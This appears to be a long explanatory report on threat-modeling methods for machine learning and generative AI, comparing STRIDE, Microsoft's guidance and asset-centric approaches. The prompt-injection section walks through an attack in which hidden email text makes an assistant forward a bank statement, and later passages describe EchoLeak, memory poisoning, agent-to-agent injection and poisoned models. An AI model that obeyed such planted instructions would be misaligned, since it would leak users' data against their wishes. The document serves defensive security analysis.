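| Trying many images until the model wrongly reports a husky | Tampering | Not mitigated | A limit on requests would help, but Rehberger had not added one |
| Changing the model file and denying it | Repudiation | Not mitigated | Rehberger was unsure whether the system logged such changes |
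| Exploiting a bug in the image-processing code | Tampering, elevation of privilege | No explicit mitigation | The code did not yet run in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the system |
| Altering the stored model | Tampering, spoofing, denial of service, repudiation | Weak mitigation | Rehberger was still considering signatures that would reveal a change |
| Reading the stored model | Information disclosure | Accepted | Only an upload limit had stopped Rehberger from publishing it |
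| Deleting the key to Bing's API | Denial of service, repudiation | Accepted | The key had little value and was easy to replace |

Most of the gaps existed because Rehberger had not yet built the defenses, which is a common reason in ordinary software too. Rehberger also marked many of the threats as opportunities for a later attack. After the first attacks, Rehberger retrained the model on the images that had fooled it and limited the rate of requests, according to Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series*. In an attack described in a later post in the series, Rehberger scattered random pixels over a picture and kept those that raised its husky score. The score passed 50% after 451 requests, which the new limit allowed within a few hours.

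Rehberger found that most attacks on machine learning, with the exception of perturbation, fitted easily into STRIDE. Rehberger's main text settles on spoofing for perturbation, because the attacker tricks the model, but the accompanying list of threats puts it under tampering. Marshall and colleagues had compared the most serious kinds of perturbation to elevation of privilege. Since informed people put this one attack into three of STRIDE's six categories, probably none of the categories would have suggested it to someone who had never heard of it.

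Rehberger did use STRIDE to identify a threat that Microsoft's list of eleven attacks omits. Under repudiation, Rehberger asked whether anyone could prove who had replaced a model in production. In a post on this threat, Rehberger describes an attacker swapping the model file for a backdoored one and observes that people often overlook repudiation. The spam filter is exposed to the same threat at its release boundary.

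The exercise is weaker evidence that STRIDE would have been enough by itself, because Rehberger also knew the research on attacks and referred readers to *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*. Even so, the 19 published threats miss one that Microsoft's guidance would have helped find. Rehberger considered attackers who change images in transit or on disk, and ruled out poisoning by users because Husky AI didn't learn from their uploads. None of the 19 involves a stranger who publishes misleading pictures for Bing to find. The guidance's question "Who can contribute to the data sets you're training from?" would have brought up that threat.

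### Special training, and Shostack's later position

In the original post, Shostack conceded the main point in Microsoft's favour, that analysts using STRIDE would generally not discover perturbation attacks "without special training". A diagram of the clinic shows where an altered X-ray could enter, but analysts won't think to look for one unless they know that invisible noise can change a model's answer. Both sides therefore agree that engineers need to learn something new. They differ on whether it should be an extension of STRIDE or a separate list, and Shostack left that open in 2020.

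Shostack kept using diagrams to explain the new threats. In *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, two diagrams separate threats to a model, such as theft, from threats that come from it, such as a phishing email it writes. Three more show different sources of training data. Shostack admits that the diagram of Tay simplifies how Microsoft retrained it, and says the important thing is the lack of a process for checking data quality. Readers can see that gap by comparing the three diagrams, but with Tay's alone they would have to know already that such a process belonged there.

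By July 2026 Shostack had written a separate list, though only for large language models. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) keeps ordinary data flow diagrams, which need no extension for the new components, and still applies STRIDE to the whole system. It adds eight prompts, including bias and problems with training data, for the parts that use a language model. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack explains that generative AI behaves in ways that traditional threat models "weren't designed to catch".

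That goes further than the 2020 post did, but Shostack still makes the X-ray argument that a team can't learn from a general list of weaknesses how its own system will fail. A recap of Shostack's August 2026 conference talk, *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026), says that teams work through AI catalogues only to rediscover threats that STRIDE already covers. Shostack's firm sells training in threat modeling, and the white paper has no figures on whether teams find more threats with the new prompts.

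*PHANTOM-B* is for teams that call a language model, and it deliberately leaves out threats to teams that train one. For training, the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* proposes extending STRIDE and recommends the Berryville Institute's risk analysis. The spam filter's team retrains a downloaded language model every night, so the team would still need questions like Microsoft's about who reports the mail.

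## The view that analysis should start from assets and security properties

Shostack starts from a diagram of the system, and Microsoft's 2019 guidance relies heavily on a list of known attacks. Other researchers think a team should first decide what it is protecting and what would make a model secure. A team that knows only the listed attacks has no standard for judging an attack that nobody has listed yet.

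In *STRIDE-AI* (2021), Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani objected that Microsoft's 2019 guidance builds on STRIDE but doesn't define the security properties that a model should have. Instead, it relies on a taxonomy that matches deliberate failures to attacks in research papers. They were writing for security analysts who have to deal with machine learning, and thought the variety of published attacks had left those analysts confused about their job.

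### Mauri and Damiani's method

The analyst first lists the assets, meaning anything worth protecting, at each stage of a model's life, from requirements to maintenance. Mauri and Damiani sort assets into six categories, including models, tools and people, but their paper concentrates on data.

Next, the analyst lists how each asset can fail, with or without an attack. Some failures are easy to overlook. For example, engineers check a model against validation data during training, and many training jobs stop when errors on that data start to rise. Changing even one validation example could cause a false rise and end training too early.

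The analyst then needs to know which property each failure would violate. Mauri and Damiani redefined six standard security properties for machine learning, one for each STRIDE threat.

| Property | What it requires | STRIDE threat |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Anyone can verify that an output came from the model | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to the information the model uses or produces | Tampering |
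| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output | Repudiation |
| Confidentiality | Using the model reveals nothing except the input and the output | Information disclosure |
| Availability | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise | Denial of service |
| Authorisation | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive the outputs | Elevation of privilege |

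Availability changes most from its ordinary meaning. SpamBayes still answered every request after the dictionary attack, but its answers were useless, so it had become unavailable under Mauri and Damiani's definition.

Finally, the analyst matches each asset's failures to STRIDE threats. Mauri and Damiani did this in advance for seven kinds of data.

| Data asset | How it can fail | STRIDE threats |
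|---|---|---|
| Requirements | They ignore regulations or the harm a leak would do | Denial of service |
| Raw data | It doesn't represent the cases the model will meet | Spoofing, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege |
| Labelled data | Someone removes, adds or relabels enough examples | Spoofing, tampering |
| Validation data | Altered examples distort the check on training | Tampering, denial of service |
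| Augmented data (extra examples made from existing ones) | It is inconsistent with the original examples | Tampering, denial of service |
| Held-out test cases (important inputs for testing a model in use) | Good results on them no longer mean the model meets the business's goals | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Inferences (the model's outputs) | They convey little useful information | Spoofing, tampering, denial of service, elevation of privilege |

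In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) gave the same name to a different method. It is for generative AI, and they tried it on a single test chatbot.

### A definition of confidentiality

Mauri and Damiani formally define only one property, confidentiality. Their definition compares the original model with a second one, trained on the same data except that a random record replaces one of the original records. The original model keeps the replaced record confidential if an observer can learn no more about it from that model than from the second one.

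In symbols, let *f* be the training set and *F* the model trained on it. For a record *e* in *f* and a random record *r*, let

$$f' = (f \setminus \{e\}) \cup \{r\}$$

and let $F'$ be the model trained on $f'$. The training set is confidential if, for every *e* in *f*, observing *F* allows the same inferences about *e* as observing $F'$.

Suppose a user of the spam filter reports a clinic's appointment letter as "not spam". The filter trained on that report gives the letter a spam probability of 0.01, while one trained without it gives 0.15. Someone with a copy of the letter could submit it, see the unusually low score and suspect that a user had received and reported it. This is membership inference, which the 2019 guidance left to the privacy team. Under Mauri and Damiani's definition it is a breach of confidentiality, and an analyst could recognise it as one without having heard of the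 attack.

The definition is extremely strict if "the same" means exactly the same, because a model can't learn anything from records that don't affect it. Differential privacy allows a small, measured difference. Some models don't come close to either standard. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, classifies each item by finding the most similar training example, so anyone who receives the model also receives the training data.

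Mauri and Damiani's own mapping wouldn't lead an analyst to this definition. The definition is about a labelled training set, but the mapping lists only authenticity and integrity for labelled data. An analyst who used it to assess the spam filter's training data would check for spoofing and tampering but might never ask what the filter reveals about its users' mail.

### The energy company

Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a system at Light-source, a large European renewable energy company. Sensors at power stations send readings to a card called a data logger, which signs them so the company can detect any later change. The company's platform adds labels to the readings and sends them to a separate platform, TOREADOR, which trains a model to predict equipment failures.

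They identified nine data and model assets and examined one in detail, the stream of training data between the two platforms. It needed integrity and authenticity, so the threats to consider were tampering and spoofing. For each threat they drew a threat tree, a diagram of the conditions an attacker would have to meet. An attacker could tamper with the stream by injecting false readings or switching the labels on real ones. The signatures ruled out false readings but not switched labels, because the company adds the labels after the loggers sign the data.

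An ordinary review could easily miss this useful finding, because an engineer who hears that the training data is signed may well check no further. Separating the readings from their labels shows that the signature protects only one of them.

The method was less helpful in deciding what to fix first. Mauri and Damiani scored the two threats with DREAD, a five-scale system that Microsoft had largely given up. Tampering averaged 4.4 out of 10 and spoofing 4.0, both medium risks. The threats would have tied if an analyst had lowered one tampering score by two points. Mauri and Damiani acknowledged that DREAD gives inconsistent results and used it only for a quick estimate.

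### Seventy-eight risks and nine components

McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning organised their analysis by component in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2020), published two months after Microsoft's guidance. They saw the field repeating a mistake from the early days of software security, when people fixed one publicised bug after another and paid little attention to how they built the software.

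They drew a generic system with nine components:

- raw data in the world
- the assembly of datasets
- the datasets themselves
- the learning algorithm
- evaluation
- inputs
- the model
- the inference algorithm
- outputs

McGraw and colleagues attached 78 risks to these nine components and suggested controls for some of the risks. A team matches its own system to the components and reads the risks under each, as McGraw and colleagues illustrate with Google's translation system.

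McGraw and colleagues describe an attack as a coordinated exploit of a set of risks. Microsoft lists data poisoning as a single entry with two variants. The Berryville analysis, by contrast, puts untrustworthy sources under raw data, attacks on labelling under dataset assembly, and slowly misleading a system that keeps learning under three different components. An engineer in charge of labelling can therefore find the risks to labelling without knowing anything about poisoning in general. But somebody has to combine these risks to see how an attack would work, so McGraw and colleagues added a separate map of six kinds of attack.

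Organising the analysis by component also brings in problems that can arise without an attacker. Their top ten risks include overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, and results that nobody can reproduce. Another list, of ten risks to the system as a whole, begins with discrimination, which Shostack had found largely missing from Microsoft's guidance.

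Shostack reviewed the analysis on the Shostack + Friends Blog in February 2020 and called it an important step, but found the list hard to use. Some risks overlapped, such as the confidentiality of raw data and its storage. The list also mixed attackers' actions with things that could go wrong and with the consequences. He expected the analysis to take longer than a session with STRIDE and considered it "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool". He also suspected that it would work best for people who already specialised in machine learning security, though Microsoft had written its guidance because there were so few of them.

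### ThreatFinderAI

Software can do some of the work of looking up threats. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a web tool with 72 symbols for AI assets. The user names the most important asset and the security property it needs, then draws the system with the symbols. The tool extracts the assets from the drawing and searches public catalogues for threats to them. The user keeps the relevant threats, and the tool suggests defenses and can simulate the financial losses from the remaining risk.

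To test the tool, four experts first built a threat model of a healthcare data platform by hand and found 44 threats. Seven people who reported no knowledge of cybersecurity, including a pharmacist and a lawyer, then used the tool to model the same platform. According to the experts, four of the seven found all the relevant threats. One of the four was the pharmacist, who had struggled to identify the assets. The participants' usability scores averaged about 62 out of 100, which von der Assen and colleagues considered acceptable.

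The result is less impressive than it sounds because the tool's database of 96 threats included all 44 that the experts had found. A participant who drew the right assets and accepted every suggestion would also have found them all. Von der Assen and colleagues noted that users still had to discard less relevant threats, but they didn't report how many the participants wrongly kept. Nobody did the exercise without the tool for comparison.

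A second trial shows how much the analysis depends on the first choice of asset. A law firm wanted a language model to draft objection letters from its customer records and from case files supplied by another company. The firm chose customer data as its main asset and confidentiality as its main goal. It identified three threats: leaks through the prompt, sensitive material in the output, and theft from the customer database. These led to sensible defenses, such as removing names before the data reaches the model. But the firm missed prompt injection, even though instructions hidden in an outside case file might have made the model reveal customer data.

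Seven practitioners later rated ThreatFinderAI the best of three methods, though none of the three covered supply-chain threats (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, 2026).

### Assets on an ordinary diagram

Some researchers kept Microsoft's diagrams and added the new assets to them. Wilhjelm and Younis (2020), in *A Threat Analysis Methodology for Security Requirements Elicitation*, used a data flow diagram and STRIDE to look for threats to an example system. They then ranked the threats with Microsoft's bug bar for machine learning and took defenses from Microsoft's catalogue of attacks. In effect, they used the 2019 guidance as a supplement, as its authors intended.

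In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2025), Jaal and Bahsi objected that Wilhjelm and Younis drew the model as a single process, which hid the difference between the stored model and the software that runs it. They also found Mauri and Damiani's method complex for security staff who don't know safety engineering, and couldn't tell how its threats followed from its diagram.

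Their example was a healthcare system that collects readings from patients' sensors and uses a model to support medical decisions. They drew the store of trained models as a data store. Some earlier studies had drawn the model as an outside party, which STRIDE checks only for spoofing and repudiation. An engineer following those diagrams would have had no reason to check whether an attacker could alter or copy the model.

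Jaal and Bahsi found 18 threats to the machine learning parts of the system. Eight were attacks on machine learning, such as poisoning, and ten were conventional, such as replacing the stored model. Four outside experts agreed that the threats were relevant but also named some that the analysis had left out or barely covered, including insiders and backdoors.

### What assets and properties add to the spam filter

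Suppose the spam filter's team now lists its data assets. Its diagram shows training data and a finished model but no validation data, so somebody asks how the nightly job decides that a new model is good enough to release. The job sets aside a tenth of the day's user reports and tests the model on those. If the reports are poisoned, the test is too, and a model that has learned to hide the clinic's letters will pass. The team had not found this problem using the seven questions from Microsoft's guidance. It can fix the problem with a permanent set of test messages that staff have labelled by hand, including some appointment letters.

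In the Berryville analysis, McGraw and colleagues also warn about loops, in which a model's output gets back into its training data, and repeat a rumour that Google Translate once learned from its own translations. The spam filter has a loop too, because users mostly report the mail they see, and the filter decides what they see. If it wrongly hides mail from a newly opened clinic, few people will find it and press "not spam", so the next night's training data will contain little to correct the mistake. The team could ask volunteers to check their spam folders every week.

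The six properties work less well against the filter's main weakness, false reports. Mauri and Damiani's definition of integrity forbids changes by unauthorised third parties, but the users who file reports are authorised. Availability doesn't help with a targeted attack either, since a filter that hides only one clinic's letters still gives useful answers about other mail. The authorisation property can't apply, because a spam filter exists to judge mail from strangers. The team would have to rely on the earlier step of listing failures, which does include spurious labels.

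In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) offer a better way to describe this weakness. They divide integrity into four capabilities that an attacker might have. One is to "contribute", which means adding data to an asset without being able to read it. A user of the spam filter fully controls one report, which lets them contribute to the training set and so influence the model. This description applies whether or not the user has permission. The team can also reuse it when someone invents a new attack, whereas a team that starts from attacks has to re-examine the whole product each time.

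### Effort and decisions

A full analysis would take a lot of work. The nine assets in the energy company's system produced 26 combinations of asset and threat, and Mauri and Damiani's paper works through two of them. Neither they nor Jaal and Bahsi reported how long their analysis took.

An analysis that starts from assets still needs a list of attacks. Mauri and Damiani list known attacks beside each data asset, ThreatFinderAI searches catalogues of them, and Jaal and Bahsi took some of their threats from Microsoft's 2019 guidance. The approach is therefore better at showing where a known kind of attack could enter a particular system than at discovering new kinds. Microsoft has since adopted assets as its starting point, advising teams in February 2026 to "start with assets, not attacks" and counting users' trust among the assets.

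It is still unclear whether a longer list of assets leads to better decisions. Jaal and Bahsi left ranking out of their study, and one of their experts asked for it. Participants in the ThreatFinderAI workshop identified threats but didn't have to choose which to fix. For the spam filter, adding the validation data and the loop to the list changed what the team would build. Working through every property of every asset would probably have added much less, and the team would still need something like Microsoft's severity ratings to decide what to fix first.

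## The view that generative AI needs a different kind of threat model

The spam filter can only score a message, but an assistant built on a language model can summarise it, search the mailbox for related mail and send a reply. In February 2026 Microsoft published two posts arguing that systems like this assistant break the assumptions behind older threat modeling methods.

Yonatan Zunger, a deputy chief information security officer at Microsoft, wrote the first, in which Microsoft extended the SDL to AI. He argued that AI "dissolves the discrete trust zones" that the SDL had assumed. Conventional software keeps commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as one stream of text, along with any documents, saved notes and results from other programs that the developers include.

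In the second post, on threat modeling, Microsoft added that a model can respond differently to the same input. A team therefore has to consider a range of behaviour, including rare but serious failures. The problem is worse when the model can call other programs (tools) or the system keeps text for later conversations (memory), because one bad response can then cause trouble in those programs or conversations.

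### Prompt injection in an email assistant

Suppose the company behind the spam filter adds an assistant that can read a user's mailbox and send mail. A stranger could attack it like this:

1. The stranger sends the user what looks like a newsletter. At the bottom, in white text on a white background, is a request to forward the user's latest bank statement to the stranger.
2. The mail server delivers the message, which contains no malicious software and gets a low spam score.
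3. The next morning, the user asks the assistant to summarise the new mail.
4. The company's software builds a prompt, the text it will give to the model, by joining the company's instructions, the user's request and the text of every new email.
5. The model writes its response piece by piece, predicting each time what should follow all the text so far. It may continue as if the stranger's request were part of the task.
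6. The response includes a command to forward the statement, and the software carries it out with the user's permissions.

The newsletter first crosses a trust boundary at the mail server, which only stores it, so it does no harm there. The boundary fails when the software builds the prompt. Until then, the system has a record of who wrote each piece of text. The prompt combines the pieces into a single text, and nothing reliably gives the stranger's sentences less authority than the company's. The harm occurs when the software treats the model's response as the user's wishes.

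In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) calls this attack "indirect" because the attacker isn't the person using the model. The hidden request could also be in a web page, a shared document, an image or the output of a tool. Microsoft lists the attack among the most widely used techniques in the AI flaws people reported to it.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security privately told Microsoft about such a flaw, now known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot can read an employee's email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that a single email from outside could make it collect internal information and send it to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything, only use Copilot as usual. Microsoft already screened for such emails, but this one got through. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its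 own servers in May 2025 and announced it in June.

The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists no known exploitation. EchoLeak is good evidence that prompt injection can work against a widely used product, but it doesn't show how often criminals succeed with it.

The record also contains two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 (Critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (High) from the US National Vulnerability Database. The scores differ partly because Microsoft judged that the flaw crossed a trust boundary, affecting resources beyond the component that contained it, while the database's analysts judged that it didn't. Microsoft also counted a small loss of integrity.

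*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar test attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that browses the web and can connect to a user's Gmail. The data left from the AI service's side, so an employer monitoring its staff's computers might not have noticed.

### Assets, prompts and forbidden actions

A team following the 2026 method begins by identifying what it wants to protect. For the email assistant, that includes the mail. Microsoft also lists users' safety, their trust in the system's answers, and the integrity of its instructions and actions.

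Trust is worth listing because an attacker can do harm without getting access to anything. Hidden text in an email could cause the assistant to describe a fake invoice as genuine, and the user might pay it even though no data left and no tool ran. A team that listed only databases and passwords could easily miss this. Microsoft also wants teams to consider harm without an attacker, such as users mistaking a fluent but wrong summary for expert judgement.

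Next, the team draws the system as it works in practice, including how the software assembles each prompt. Microsoft calls this assembly "a first-class security boundary". For the email assistant, the team needs to draw separate arrows for the company's instructions, the user's request, mail from colleagues and mail from strangers, and show where they join. A single arrow from "mail" to "model" would hide the fact that some of the mail comes from strangers. Microsoft advises treating any point where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default.

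This seems to conflict with Zunger's claim that AI dissolves trust zones. Both can be true if the boundary is in the ordinary software around the model. That software determines what goes into the prompt and what happens to the response, and engineers can still control both.

The team then decides what the system must never do. The email assistant might have a rule that it never sends mail by itself. The team should enforce this rule by removing the assistant's ability to send mail and giving the user a button to do it. Writing the rule into the prompt isn't enough, because the model would weigh it against other text.

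Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defenses, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. One of its probabilistic defenses, Spotlighting, can put a special character between the words of an outside document and tell the model not to take instructions from text marked that way. This usually helps the model tell the document apart from its actual instructions, but it can still confuse them. One deterministic defense is that Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but only the user can send it.

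Asking for approval has limits too, since a user can approve a bad draft, and EchoLeak involved no step for the user to approve. So the 2026 method also calls for narrow permissions, lists of allowed destinations and checks on outputs before data leaves the system. If a team can't defend a feature without unacceptable harm to someone, Microsoft says to rethink the feature.

### A failure that happens once in a million times

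Risk managers often rank threats by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft says this doesn't work for systems used on a massive scale, because something that happens once in a million interactions "may occur thousands of times per day".

If the assistant handles *n* requests a day and each has a probability *p* of a certain failure, the expected number of failures a day is *np*. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

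$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* equal to one in a million, the results are as follows.

| Requests a day | Expected failures a day | Chance of at least one that day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 5 million | 5 | 99.3% |
| 2 billion | 2,000 | Practically certain |

Reaching Microsoft's "thousands" of failures a day therefore takes at least two billion daily interactions. Few companies handle close to that many, but a service with five million requests a day would still see about five failures.

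Testing can't easily rule out a failure this rare. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a team would have to run about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

However, multiplying impact by likelihood doesn't give the wrong ranking just because a service is large. Suppose the assistant leaks a private email once in a million requests and gets a date wrong once in a hundred, and the team considers a leak 1,000 times as bad. Wrong dates then rank ahead of leaks by a factor of ten, whether the service handles a thousand requests a day or a billion. Scale does affect whether anyone can reasonably call the leak too unlikely to matter.

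Microsoft's better reason for putting impact first is that some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefits. Attackers also make likelihood hard to estimate, because once someone finds wording that works, they can send it to every user, and the failures are no longer independent accidents.

Under the 2026 method, a team ranks threats by impact and uses likelihood to decide how to respond. With five million requests a day, the team would work on the leak first. Staff could investigate about five leaks a day by hand, but the roughly 50,000 wrong dates would need an automatic check. The method is less helpful to a team with ten catastrophic threats and time to fix three. That team would probably have to choose among them by likelihood or the cost of each fix.

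Putting impact first wasn't new at Microsoft, whose bug bar already left likelihood out of its severity ratings.

### Tools, memory and agents on the diagram

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps. Its tools and memory can go on an ordinary data flow diagram, with tools as processes and memory as a data store. The old rule that every data store needs a writer and a reader is useful here. If the email assistant saves notes while reading mail, strangers can influence what it saves, and the diagram should show them as a source.

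Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) explains that an AI system's memory lets an attacker plant something now that takes effect weeks later, in a conversation about something else, whereas an attack on a system without memory has to succeed within one prompt. In a hypothetical example from a Microsoft post, a finance chief clicks "Summarize with AI" on a blog post and forgets about it. Weeks later, an AI assistant strongly recommends a certain supplier, and the company signs a contract worth millions.

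This resembles data poisoning, except that nobody has to retrain the model. Some of the questions Marshall and colleagues asked about training data would apply to memory almost unchanged. A team should know who can add an entry and whether it could trace a bad one to its source.

Agents also pass text to one another. In a follow-up to Zunger's post, Microsoft imagines an email agent that uses a research agent to look something up. The research agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and passes them on. The email agent treats the research agent's output as trusted and forwards confidential documents. Every conventional measure of the system's health looks normal, since nothing has crashed or slowed down.

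To investigate such a case, a team needs a record of what went into each prompt, where it came from and how far the system trusted it. Microsoft recommends keeping one identifier for a whole conversation, because an attack may build up over several harmless-looking steps. It suggests that a system may not be ready for release if its makers can't reconstruct what an agent did. The records would contain users' private messages, so the team would also have to protect the records and decide how long to keep them.

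### What changed between 2019 and 2026

| | 2019 guidance | 2026 threat modeling post |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Questions about data, harm and dependencies, with a list of attacks | Assets, including users' trust |
| Main way in for an attacker | Training data, or queries to the model | Anything the system might put in a prompt |
| Setting priorities | A severity for each type of attack | The harm a failure would do |
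| Training data | The subject of many questions | A few passing mentions |

The 2019 guidance predates the term "prompt injection", which dates from 2022. Marshall and colleagues called the guidance a living document, but it still doesn't include the attack. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) announced a catalogue of the ways AI agents fail and described the taxonomy behind the 2019 guidance as covering "traditional AI systems".

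Neural net reprogramming is the closest of the eleven threats to EchoLeak, but the two are not very similar. NCC Group's *Analyzing AI application threat models* describes reprogramming as taking over a public model's computing power for a different task. The defenses that Marshall and colleagues suggested, such as strong logins and access controls, would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the attacker had no Copilot account and the request came from the victim's account.

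Other parts of the 2019 guidance remain more useful. Marshall and colleagues asked whether a model could output sensitive data and whether it returned only what its task required. Answering either question honestly might have helped a team discover EchoLeak. They also asked whether the team had defined a well-formed input for its model. That question helps with an image classifier that expects pictures of a certain size, but it is less useful for an assistant that reads email, because almost any text is well formed.

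The 2026 threat modeling post says very little about training. It lists data poisoning in a table and notes that gaps in training data can make a model less reliable in some languages. It doesn't discuss who supplied the data or how to remove a bad entry. Zunger's post does say that training data and a model's weights, the numbers it learned, need as much protection as source code. In Zunger's example, an attacker poisons an identity-checking model so that it accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle, which lets in anyone who has the picture.

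A team that fine-tunes its own language model would need both documents, and Microsoft hasn't made it easy to see how they fit together. *Complete AI threat modeling*, a page of recommended practices that Microsoft promoted as new, summarises the 2026 method. In June 2026 it still referred teams with a generative AI application that handles sensitive data to the 2019 guidance. It advised them to treat outside inputs as untrusted and isolate them from the system's instructions. The 2019 guidance explains the first half of that advice well but doesn't cover isolating text from instructions. For agents with tools, the page recommends a document from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security.

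### Whether this is an old problem

Untrusted input crossed trust boundaries long before generative AI. In 2020, Shostack doubted that machine learning changed how engineers should view those boundaries, and a drawing on the Shostack + Friends Blog shows prompt injection as one of several threats to a machine learning tool. Microsoft itself classified EchoLeak as "injection", a long-established type of weakness in which a program treats part of its input as a command.

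SQL injection is the best-known member of that class. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types SQL can change what the command does. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database can't run the text as a command.

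In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text and makes no such distinction. Developers can try to impose one by training the model to prefer certain instructions or by marking which text is data, but they can't guarantee that the model will follow it. David C thought there was a good chance that prompt injection would never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection.

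Developers can't block all influence from the outside text either. As Microsoft pointed out in 2025, they put text in a prompt because they want it to affect the response. A summary has to depend on the email it summarises. The email should affect what the summary says but not what the assistant does, and even that limit wouldn't protect the user from the fake invoice.

David C instead compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its access for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage. One simple rule, which David C credits to an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the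 email assistant couldn't search the mailbox or send anything while reading a stranger's message.

That would stop the theft of the bank statement, but it would also stop the assistant from finding the order that matches a new supplier's invoice, which is the kind of task people want an assistant for. NCC Group takes much the same position and recommends treating the model as a potential attacker.

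The critics are right that an ordinary diagram can reveal the problem, since it can show the stranger's email going into the prompt. But the usual next step, validating the input, can't be relied on here. The most useful part of the 2026 posts is their advice that teams should expect some attacks to get through.

Even for generative AI, Microsoft mostly recommends familiar defenses, such as narrow permissions and human approval. It also exaggerates the contrast when it says that traditional threat modeling assumes teams can remove risks completely, since accepting a risk has long been a standard response.

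Some researchers have concluded that STRIDE needs another category. In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) added an "A" for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection and unsafe tool use, and trained models to find all seven kinds of threat in system diagrams. Their dataset had about 1,200 records, all generated and labeled automatically. Results on such data can show that a model learned the labels, but not that engineers using the original six categories would have missed the threats.

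### Guidance after February 2026

Zunger promised further advice on six subjects: threat modeling, monitoring, memory, the identity and permissions of agents, publishing models, and shutting systems down safely. Several later Microsoft publications cover some of these. In June, Microsoft (2026) added seven categories to its catalogue of agent failures, drawing on a year of tests by its own red team. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), published in October, compares agents to insiders whose risk a company has to contain, though much of the post announces products.

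Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* tells teams to assume some attacks will succeed when designing systems, and warns that detection tools will occasionally block legitimate actions. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that one of its email security products would look for messages written to manipulate AI assistants and quarantine those detected with high confidence. This should stop some attacks before they reach a prompt. But EchoLeak bypassed a filter with a similar purpose, and David C warns that attackers can rephrase a request in endless ways.

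Microsoft returned to the subject of training data in November with *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which describes how a poisoned dataset or a poisoned copy of a model can make a coding agent run an attacker's commands. An agent's threat model therefore has to include the data used to train the model, even if every prompt the agent receives is harmless.

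## Can a team tell whether its training data has been poisoned?

A team that adds training data to its threat model still has to find out whether the data is sound. In the 2019 guidance, Marshall and colleagues first ask review teams, "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" This may be the hardest of the fifty questions, and the answer depends heavily on what the attacker wants.

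### Spoiling a model or aiming at one case

Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse in general. Targeted poisoning makes it wrong about chosen cases and leaves the rest alone.

Marshall and colleagues' example of indiscriminate poisoning is the SQL injection attack on the oil futures website. In their example of targeted poisoning, someone reports a legitimate antivirus program as malware until a security model learns to block it. The two kinds can overlap, since an attacker who controls the oil figures could spoil all of them or change a few so that the customer loses one particular bet.

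Siva Kumar and colleagues show how much harm poisoning can do by citing a medical experiment from *Manipulating Machine Learning*. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) trained models on patients' records to predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and then planted false records in the training data. When 8% of the records were false, half of the patients' doses changed by about 75% or more. For someone on the median dose of 30 milligrams a week, that would mean taking less than 8 milligrams or more than 52. The training set was small, so 8% was only about 40 records.

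In the main experiments, the attacker knew the training data and the learning method. But when Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker only a similar set of records to practise on, the planted records did slightly more damage to the warfarin models.

A team with trustworthy test records would notice this attack, because it was indiscriminate. Across the three datasets tested, the attacks multiplied the average squared error by as much as 156. Targeted poisoning is much harder to notice. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) passed on the researchers' warning that "focused attacks" could stop victims from receiving specific messages. A filter that hides one clinic's appointment letters still sorts everyone else's mail correctly, so its overall accuracy hardly changes.

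### Counting a million records a day

Marshall and colleagues recommend measuring the training data every day and raising an alarm when it shifts. Suppose a large mail provider trains on one million reported messages a day, and 1% of them mention a clinic or hospital. The provider expects 10,000 such messages, but the number varies by chance. If the messages are independent, the standard deviation is

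$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)} = \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 100$$

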